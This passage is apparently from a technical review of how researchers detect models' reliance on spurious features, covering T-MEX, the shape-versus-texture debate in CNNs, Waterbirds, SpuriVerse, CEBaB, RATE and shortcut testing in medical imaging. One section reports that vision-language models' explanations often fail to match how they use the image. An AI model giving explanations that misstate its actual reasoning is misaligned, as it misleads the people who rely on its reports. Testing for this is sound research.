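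Yao and colleagues tried the small case in a simulation, using the multiview method that Gamella and colleagues tested. They compared a fully trained model, a model trained for only 51 steps, and a copy of the fully trained model with 0.2 times the second variable added and 0.1 times the third subtracted. The scores are averages over 50 data sets.

| Model | T-MEX | R², first variable | R², second variable | R², third variable |
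|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The fully trained model's T-MEX is close to the expected 0.1, although its R² for the other two variables is high. Mixing those variables in made their R² fall, the opposite of what someone using R² to detect contamination would expect. T-MEX detected both contaminations in every data set.

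T-MEX counts contaminations but does not measure their size, so the contaminated model scored worse than the barely trained one, even though it tracked the first variable much better. With enough data, the tests will detect even a trace of an unwanted variable.

Joshi and colleagues find that T-MEX does not fully satisfy any of the four properties they want from such a score, and they recommend R² when factors are correlated. Yao and colleagues reject R² because it measures whether a variable can be predicted, not whether a part of the representation measures it exclusively. R² computed from the whole representation is suited to checking whether the representation encodes a factor, while T-MEX is suited to checking whether a part of it depends on anything other than that factor. Of the 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, 25 used MCC, nine used R² and none used T-MEX.

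### Grooming ants

Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to real data from ISTAnt, where the "part" is a classifier's output. ISTAnt contains 44 videos of groups of three ants, recorded in a randomized trial that studied whether an exposure changes how much the ants groom. People labelled grooming in only some of the videos. A classifier supplies the missing labels, and researchers then compare the amount of grooming with and without the exposure.

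An accurate classifier can still distort this comparison. Suppose ants groom in 20% of frames in both groups, and the classifier's only errors are labeling 5% of the exposed group's non-grooming frames as grooming. If the groups are the same size, the classifier is 98% accurate, but it produces a false difference between them, with 24% grooming in the exposed group and 20% in the other.

T-MEX detects this kind of error by testing whether the prediction is independent of the exposure given the true label. This is the earlier comparison of domains within each class, with the exposure as the domain. Unlike with shape, the test cannot penalize a correct answer here, because the classifier only has to measure the label itself.

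Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, and considered those with an accuracy above 80%. Classifiers that passed the test had higher accuracy on average, and their estimates of the exposure's effect were closer to the truth. The difference in the size of the error was statistically significant (p = 0.0047). But the classifiers were not independent, because they all used the same videos and pretrained features, so the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

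A direct check of the estimated effect needs a validation set that closely resembles the population in the trial. T-MEX does not, but it still needs the true values of latent features, which here came from people who watched the videos. To test a part meant to measure only the shape of a digit, T-MEX would need true values for shape and for every other latent feature that might have influenced that part.

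## Shape against texture in natural photographs

An ordinary photograph of a cat comes with no record of the cat's true shape, so researchers cannot compare a model's representation with it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) instead made images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and recorded which class people and networks chose. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

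The experiment is relevant to domain generalization because shape often stays the same when texture changes. A sketch of a dog, for example, keeps the dog's outline but not the texture of its fur.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten in each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane. They also collected 48 images of textures, three per category. The animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, while the textures for manufactured objects were often many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side.

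They combined the two sets with style transfer, which adjusts an image until a trained network's responses match the layout of one picture and the surface statistics of another. This produced 1,280 images, and they excluded the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build their representations up from small patches, classified the same images. The score is

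shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

where a shape answer names the category of the shape and a texture answer names that of the texture. Answers that name neither drop out.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks had correctly classified every source image. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet prefer texture.

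Geirhos et al. then gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but it has less need to when texture also predicts the class, as it does in ordinary photographs. On those photographs, a variant called BagNet-9, which cannot combine information across regions larger than 9 by 9 pixels, included the correct class in its top five predictions 70% of the time.

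Shape bias measures how often a network follows shape rather than texture when the two disagree, so a network can use shape and still have a low shape bias. For example, the ideal model for the coloured digits, which used shape only to adjust its confidence, would have a shape bias of 0% against colour, the same as a model that had never learned shape.

### Four objections to the hybrid images

Style transfer does not isolate texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point to an image that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs. Contours and parts of chairs remain visible, so a network that classifies the image as a chair may be using their shape.

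Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, looked for this leakage across many networks. Across classes, accuracy on the texture cue in the hybrid images correlated with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, which are pure shape images. This is as expected if the texture contained some shape, but part of the correlation could also arise because some classes are easy to recognize in any form.

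In style-transferred images, one cue often overwhelms the other. The texture covers the background as well as the object, and a CNN pools evidence from the whole image. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard that is unrecognizable under an elephant's skin. In an earlier control, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, as expected if background texture adds to the bias, although they found the results harder to interpret.

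The human score has a similar weakness. Burgert and colleagues note that the response icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape. When Geirhos and colleagues asked a separate group to ignore shape and pick the texture, that group still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers took this as a sign that people find shape hard to ignore, but the textures may also have been hard to recognize. Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues, and people got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%.

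Because shape bias is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how often a network recognizes shape or texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. If shape bias rises during training, the network may have learned more about shape or only become worse at recognizing texture.

The fourth objection concerns the list of permitted answers. Suppose a network's first three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog. If the scoring considers only cat and dog, it counts the network's answer as "cat", although its first guess was "rabbit". In Kim and colleagues' data, this restriction makes little difference for a standard ResNet-50, whose shape bias is 22% with restricted answers and 18 to 19% with all 1,000 classes. It makes more difference after strong adversarial training, which uses images altered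 slightly to cause errors. The network with the strongest adversarial training had a shape bias of 74% with restricted answers and 90% with all classes.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. This tests how much recognition depends on that cue, whereas a hybrid image, in which cues conflict, shows which cue dominates.

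They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and four alterations:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

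Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and either chose a written category name or pressed a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
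| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin (a transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images and captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50's performance dropped far more from the loss of local shape than from the loss of texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture, and that the hybrid images may have revealed a reliance on local shape. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them. Exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall.

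Transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer, had no clear advantage as a group. The ViT's results were close to those of the ResNet-50 with modern training. CLIP's results were closest to people's, but the reason may be the number of images it learned from (400 million) rather than their captions.

The size of the gap between networks and people depends partly on the scoring. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above one half. When they accepted the most probable category instead, ConvNeXtV2 kept 75% of its accuracy without local shape, almost the same as people. The standard ResNet-50 rose only to 36%.

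### When texture is worth using

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical data sets and five sets of aerial and satellite images. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant performance on unaltered images, because the data sets had different numbers of classes.

Shuffling harmed the medical and remote-sensing models less than the models trained on everyday photographs. Most of the medical models lost a good deal of accuracy without colour, except on chest X-rays, which were already grey. Reducing texture did moderate harm to the models for tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on those for skin lesions and retinas. The remote-sensing models depended most on texture, and also on colour. Fields and residential areas often have a characteristic pattern but no characteristic outline.

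A model that relies heavily on shape does not necessarily rely on stable features. For farmland, texture may be exactly what a model should learn. Colour helps to identify stained tissue, but it is unstable because it also changes with the stain and the scanner. The image alterations measure how much a model relies on a cue that a person has defined, but someone who knows the domains must still judge whether that cue is stable.

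### Equal damage, opposite answer

Comparing 28% with 80% is fair only if the two alterations are equally severe. Burgert and colleagues measured how each alteration affected simple image statistics. The 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape score and all of the texture score. A bilateral filter with almost the same settings as the one in the experiment left 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score. The test therefore disrupted shape more severely than texture, which it reduced by about half.

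These statistics are not a common scale either. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, show that moving an image five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape scores, although anyone can still recognize the object. They instead measure how much each alteration blurs the distinction between categories:

1. Compute a fixed set of hand-designed features for every unaltered photograph. These record the strength of patterns at different scales, positions and colours.
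2. Find the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories.
3. In this fixed space, divide the spread between the category averages by the spread within categories. Call the result J.
4. Alter the photographs and compute J again.

Their semantic degradation index (SDI) is

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean.

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. A blur and a distortion with the same SDI remove about the same share of the separation between categories.

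Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which reduces texture, with smooth warping, which disrupts shape. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. This suggests that the CNNs relied more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the earlier result to unmatched damage. But they also replaced the shuffle with warping, which leaves no cuts in the image, and this change could explain part of the reversal. The common scale also depends on the chosen features. Other measures of the separation between categories gave broadly similar trends, but the warping might score as more damaging if the features captured outlines better.

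Block edges alone can lower a model's score. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the block edges of a shuffled image over the original without moving any pieces. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 after a real shuffle, so roughly half of the loss occurred with every piece in place. The lines had a much smaller effect on ConvNeXtV2, which scored 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 after the shuffle. The lines also interrupt some of the object's contours, so the control does not completely separate the effect of unfamiliar edges from that of lost shape.

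### Separate images for each cue

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, that shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. Each category has 300 source photographs.

To make a shape image, a program separated the object from its background, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cut patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranged them, which removed the outline and the arrangement of parts. People then removed unclear images, but the main findings were similar without this step.

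The researchers tested the cues with 88 participants, 66 on REFINED-BIAS and 22 on the older hybrid images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if people used 16 answers equally often, two of them would agree by chance about 6% of the time, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean they agreed about a third of the time.

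| | Agreement (κ) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS, shape | 0.98 | 99% |
| REFINED-BIAS, texture | 0.80 | 87% |
| Hybrid images, shape | 0.73 | 78% |
| Hybrid images, texture | 0.29 | 42% |

The new images are clearly easier to recognize, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates their advantage because participants had to name two cues in each hybrid image and only one in each new image.

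For each image, Kim and colleagues rank the network's possible answers and take the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank. Shape sensitivity is the average of these reciprocals over the shape images, and texture sensitivity is the average over the texture images. If the correct answers rank first, second and hundredth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.50. Accuracy would be 33%, because the second and third images would both count as equally wrong.

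Relative preference for shape is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. Sensitivities of 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%, but reporting both sensitivities alongside the ratio distinguishes these cases.

### How the conclusions about networks change

These figures from Kim and colleagues compare the old score with the new ones. The first four networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training.

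| | Shape bias on hybrid images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Also trained on stylized photographs | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Trained on mixtures of images | 20.5% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| BagNet-9 | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The standard ResNet-50 shows a strong preference for texture on the hybrid images but none on the new measure, since 0.56/(0.56 + 0.57) is about 0.5. Training on mixtures of images greatly improves its recognition of contours but slightly lowers its shape bias on the hybrid images. Adversarial training raises that shape bias to 73.8% while making the network worse at recognizing both shape and texture.

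The old score may still accurately measure how often a network follows shape when texture contradicts it. An adversarially trained network could do so more often even if it recognizes contours less well, so the score of 73.8% is not evidence that the network learned more about shape.

Kim and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When measured on the hybrid images, networks that differed only in training tended to be more accurate if they preferred texture, but those that differed only in architecture tended to be more accurate if they preferred shape. With REFINED-BIAS, a preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. As the networks' numbers were stored with less precision, accuracy fell while shape bias on the hybrid images rose. Both new sensitivities fell, which is easier to reconcile with a network losing information.

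To test their new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues checked whether it showed the effects they expected from five kinds of training. They expected four to increase the preference for shape and the fifth, adversarial training, to leave it unchanged. The REFINED-BIAS results matched all five expectations. Results from the hybrid images matched only one, the shift towards shape after training on distorted textures. The suppression method of Burgert and colleagues indicated a shift towards texture after training designed to encourage a preference for shape.

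This support is weaker than it appears because the expectations are not measured facts. Adversarial training, for example, might change how networks resolve conflicts between shape and texture. Two of the five groups also contained only three networks. BagNet-9 provides a firmer check because it cannot relate points more than a few pixels apart, so it cannot assemble an outline. Its shape sensitivity is 0.05, as a valid measure should show, but the hybrid images also pass this check.

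The result also depends on the choice of categories. When Kim and colleagues used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected shifts towards shape was statistically significant. Most objects a deployed model processes may be of this kind. The benchmark also measures shape and texture on different sets of categories, so the preference score compares how well a network represents hourglass contours with how well it represents strawberry skin. It does not show whether the network would use shape or texture to recognize a strawberry.

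### Three definitions of texture

All three designs replace the unrecorded feature with something a program can do to an image. Their definitions differ.

| Design | What counts as shape | What counts as texture |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid images | The contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form | A region with the same statistics throughout, including a crowd of bottles |
| Suppression | The spatial arrangement and contours of the whole object and its parts | Repeated patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail |
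| REFINED-BIAS | Geometric structure that does not repeat | A pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes |

In a hybrid image made from a crowd of bottles, an answer based on the bottles' necks counts as a texture answer, although Burgert and colleagues would call a bottle's neck local shape. A cheetah's spots are texture in REFINED-BIAS, but a bilateral filter meant to suppress texture may leave much of the spot pattern in the image because it preserves strong edges.

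The dispute is therefore partly about what "texture" and "shape" mean. A network that recognizes objects from medium-sized pieces, with little use of how they fit together, could count as preferring "texture" in the first experiment and as depending on "local shape" in the second. The photographs were 224 pixels wide, so the 3 by 3 shuffle preserves pieces about 75 pixels across and the 6 by 6 shuffle preserves pieces about 37 pixels across. The standard ResNet-50 recognizes objects fairly well from the larger pieces and badly from the smaller ones.

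The altered images are also unlike the training data, as were the redrawn features in the synthetic experiments. Geirhos and colleagues had turned to style transfer partly because networks do badly on line drawings when they have been trained on nothing similar. Kim and colleagues chose categories that CNNs could still recognize, and their CNNs averaged 46% accuracy on the contours and 63% on the texture patches. Some of the remaining errors on the contours may come from the unfamiliar white lines on a black background rather than from a failure to learn shape.

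A network can also look less reliant on a cue than it is if it was trained on images like the altered ones in the test. Many modern training methods erase parts of images or paste pieces of one into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such training resembles their alterations. The modern ResNet-50's improvement from 28% to 62% may therefore come partly from training on fragmented images.

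### Findings common to all three designs

Standard CNNs are worse than people at recognizing objects by shape when texture is missing or misleading. On the hybrid images, people chose the shape in 96% of their decisions and ResNet-50 in 22%. When texture was reduced, people kept 98% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 kept 80%. People identified 99% of the contours in REFINED-BIAS correctly and CNNs identified 46%, although people chose from a short list and the networks from 1,000 classes.

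Training can also change a network's use of shape without changing its architecture, so a preference for texture is not a fixed property of CNNs. Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, modern training raised its accuracy without local shape from 28% to 62%, and training on mixtures of images raised its shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83.

The claim that a standard CNN relies more on texture than on shape does not hold across these tests. The hybrid images and the matched comparison by Jiang and colleagues support it, but REFINED-BIAS shows equal reliance on the two, and the shuffled photographs suggest greater reliance on shape.

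### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which can answer questions about the picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the original hybrid images to many such models and asked which of 16 labels fitted best. Shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74%, which is higher than the 22% for ResNet-50 but well below the 96% for people.

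It is unclear whether the language model causes the increase. CLIP, the image encoder in many of these systems, has a shape bias of about 60% by itself. In 11 direct comparisons between a vision-language model and its own encoder, the difference in shape bias was statistically significant in only four, two in each direction. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training shifted image encoders from texture towards shape on a small set of images whose shape and texture conflict.

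The wording of a prompt can change which cue a model follows. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by varying the prompt, with little change in accuracy. A single shape-bias figure for such a model therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. The result also means that a model can encode a cue it does not use under the default prompt.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on seven other conflicts, such as an object against written text, but not on shape against texture. The nearest case combines the coarse pattern of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse image 79.5% of the time, while no model did so more than 61.0%. The fine detail contains sharp outlines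 as well as texture, so this result does not show a texture bias.

Prompts could steer the four main models almost perfectly between the left and right halves of a picture. On the coarse and fine images, the best prompts the researchers found led the models to choose the requested cue only 48% to 68% of the time. The researchers then trained 32 extra input vectors for the image encoder of two of the models, leaving the models unchanged. With these vectors, those two models chose the requested cue 87% to 99% of the time, so their earlier failure to follow the prompt does not show that they were unable to use the cue.

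Shape bias counts only which cue's class a model chooses, so a model that gives one cue's class a probability of 51% and the other's 49% on every image looks completely biased. The study therefore also measures how close the choices are. For two cues, it computes 1 − |q₁ − q₂|, where q₁ and q₂ are the model's probabilities for the two classes, rescaled to add up to 1. The nearly undecided model scores 0.98, and a model that is certain of one cue scores 0. The real models' average scores were low on every conflict, so their choices were seldom close.

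## Labelling or editing the features in real data

When a dataset of ordinary photographs or texts doesn't record a feature, researchers can have people or other models label it in each example, then check whether the model under test does worse when the feature points to the wrong answer. They can also edit the feature in real examples and see whether the model's output changes.

### Worst-group accuracy

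The Waterbirds benchmark pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. A model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds in the training set appear on the matching background. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups (*HSFM*, 2026). Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test photographs as follows.

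| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Waterbird on water | 230 | 207 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 943 | 94.3% |

The average accuracy is 94.3%, but the worst-group accuracy is 50%. The model classifies waterbirds much less accurately on land than on water, which suggests that it relies on the background. But the worst group is often small. With only 20 photographs, a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%.

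Real models show the same pattern. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 90.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% for ordinary training. Group DRO, which uses the group labels in training to reduce the worst group's loss, nearly closes the gap. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that it reaches an average accuracy of 93.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%.

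A score of 91.4% is good evidence about the background but not about other spurious features. Suppose a photographer's watermark appears on 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, regardless of background. A model that uses only the watermark is 95% accurate in all four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is also 95%. Dividing the photographs by watermark would reveal a group with an accuracy of zero, but someone has to think of the watermark first. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reflects this limit by defining worst-group accuracy over "pre-defined subgroups". Labelling every feature is also impractical, because ten two-valued features and two classes already give 2,048 groups, most of which would be nearly empty.

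### Starting from a model's mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, did not choose the spurious features in advance. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, from the mistakes of GPT-4o, a vision-language model, on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images:

1. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of the questions wrongly.
2. GPT-4o then reviewed these errors, attributed 1,717 of them to spurious correlations and named the features that might be responsible. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these cases and corrected the named features where necessary.
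3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the spurious feature and one without it. For example, a person might hold an umbrella on a sunny day, which could lead a model to answer that it is raining.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene, and people checked them against the descriptions.
5. Yang and colleagues kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

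This left 124 spurious correlations. Each has its original question and ten generated pictures that contain the feature, for a total of 1,364 questions.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Two models tied for the best score on the original questions, 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same two models scored 73% and 78% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are partly due to selection, since every original question had already misled GPT-4o and may well mislead similar models. Selection affects the generated pictures less. The best model on them, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

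A case can also pass the 30-point rule by luck. If a model's true accuracy is 70% with or without the feature, a gap this large will appear between two sets of ten pictures about 11% of the time. If three such models err independently, at least one will show the gap about 29% of the time. But 64% of the 194 cases passed, so luck cannot explain all the passes.

Starting from a model's errors reveals shortcuts that nobody had listed, but it misses any shortcut that gave the right answer. Human reviewers also saw only the cases in which GPT-4o had detected the problem.

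Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the correlations in SpuriVerse and tested it on the others. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that the model learned to avoid shortcuts, which it had relied on to answer some ordinary questions. But the most tempting answer is usually wrong in such training data, so the model may just have learned to avoid tempting answers.

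### Reviews rewritten by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while trying to leave everything else alone. For example, they might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one. The originals and edited versions came to 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each text for all four aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

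Abraham and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model, to predict the overall rating. The table shows the average effect, in stars, of changing one aspect from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model captured the real effects. Its responses to food and noise were close to people's, but its response to service was 45% larger. A test of only whether the model uses service would have missed that difference.

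The labels can also be used to check the edits. In 99% of cases, a majority of workers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal, and the comparisons use pairs of texts whose labels differ in only one aspect. But nobody labelled length, grammar or enthusiasm, and many edits changed a large part of the text.

### Edits made by generative models

Language models can make such edits far more cheaply. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score responses and help train language models. It used GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for about $60, but GPT-4o often made changes that weren't requested.

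In one test, typos were added only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero, because neither contains typos.

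Across the whole test, the estimate from a single rewrite became more biased as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. The method assumes that accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the edit, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the intended change. If GPT-4o lengthened reviews when making them positive and shortened them when making them negative, the changes in length would not cancel.

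*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also automates the choice of what to edit. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes a short program to detect each one. If a pattern predicts a label in the training data and the classifier seems to follow it, GPT-4o removes the pattern from some examples. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, judges whether the correct label is unchanged.

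Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that predicted the label, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a related model, used six. One pattern multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but neither model used it, so the models did not always rely on patterns that were strongly correlated with the label. On a set of online comments, the method recovered six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled. It also found patterns outside those labels, such as the frequency of second-person pronouns.

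An audit of 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label. If the other six changed the label, a perfect classifier's average probability for the original label could fall by up to six points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the fall is statistically significant and exceeds three points, so the smallest effects they accept could come from faulty edits.

In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) prompt a vision-language model to answer a question about an image and explain its answer, then edit the image to change a feature that the explanation cites. If the explanation identifies a tennis racket by its strings, for example, an editor replaces the strings with a solid surface. The answer may stay the same if other evidence still supports it, but the new explanation must not mention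 strings.

On 300 image-question pairs, the six models responded consistently to between 44% and 60% of the edits. An inconsistent response is evidence that the model's explanation does not match how it uses the image. Ding and colleagues stress that a consistent response shows only that this test found no problem.

### Checking that nothing else changed

Ding and colleagues locate the target object in each image and require an edit to change more than 10% of the pixels in that region and fewer than 30% of the pixels elsewhere. The second limit is loose, because it allows more than a quarter of the background to change. They exclude edits that fail twice, so the results cover only features that the editor could change.

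*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also measures pixel changes outside the target, and notes that this does not test whether the edit has the right meaning. Changing a few pixels could turn a smile into a frown, while shifting the whole image changes many pixels without affecting what it shows.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) checks meaning more directly by asking a vision-language model about features that should have stayed the same, and comparing the model's probability of answering "yes" before and after the edit. A different model guides the edits. This method can detect changes that a pixel count misses, but only in the features that the questions cover.

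### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

Some features, such as age, are hard to edit convincingly, because nobody can X-ray the same patient at 30 and at 70 with the disease unchanged. Age may also have a real causal link to the disease, so a model may be right to use it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore changes the model instead of the image. It counts the use of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

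Researchers trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. A second output predicted the patient's age from the same representation. By strengthening or reversing the training signal from this output, they made the representation encode more or less information about age. They trained five networks with each of 25 settings.

For each of the 125 networks, the researchers measured how accurately a simple model could predict age from the network's representation, and how much the network's error rates varied with age. If networks that encode less information about age are consistently fairer, the unfairness comes at least partly from using age as a shortcut. As a control, the researchers removed some patients from the training data to widen or close the age gap between patients with and without effusion.

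| Training data | Average age gap | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Gap closed | About zero | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, so the test gave the expected results on both altered data sets. It also showed that how well a network encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to how much the network uses age. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the biased data.

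The test also found a shortcut based on race in a model that detects an enlarged heart. It found none based on age in a model that recognizes acne, although that model's performance varied greatly with age. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different or be harder to recognize in some groups. But the correlation for acne was −0.18 (p = 0.075), only slightly weaker than the −0.22 that was taken as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

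Shortcut testing requires recorded ages and retraining the network many times. It tests a training method, so a hospital can't apply it to a finished product that it can't retrain.

Later studies qualify these results. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that models that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.82 on one task. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' results, because the strength of encoding can track unfairness across models on one task but predict it poorly across data sets with different age gaps. The published version, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reports that removing demographic shortcuts made models fairer on data like their training data, but this fairness did not carry over to new settings.

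Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, removes the directions that encode age and sex from a fixed representation, which usually makes disease prediction worse. The model may have been using age and sex as a shortcut, or the disease and ageing may change the image in similar ways. To distinguish these explanations, Sharma pairs each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer predict the disease. If removing the directions still makes prediction worse, the disease and the demographic features probably overlap in the image.

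The removal lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and task, by up to 0.09. After matching, no loss was larger than the test's resolution of 0.005. Sharma concludes that each model had used a shortcut. One eye data set was too small to match on sex as well as age.

Sharma also planted overlaps of known size. In one retinal model, a moderate planted overlap increased the loss before matching from 0.022 to 0.081, but the matched test attributed only 0.004 to overlap, which is below its resolution. The test could therefore have missed a real overlap of that size.

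### When the labeller makes the same mistakes

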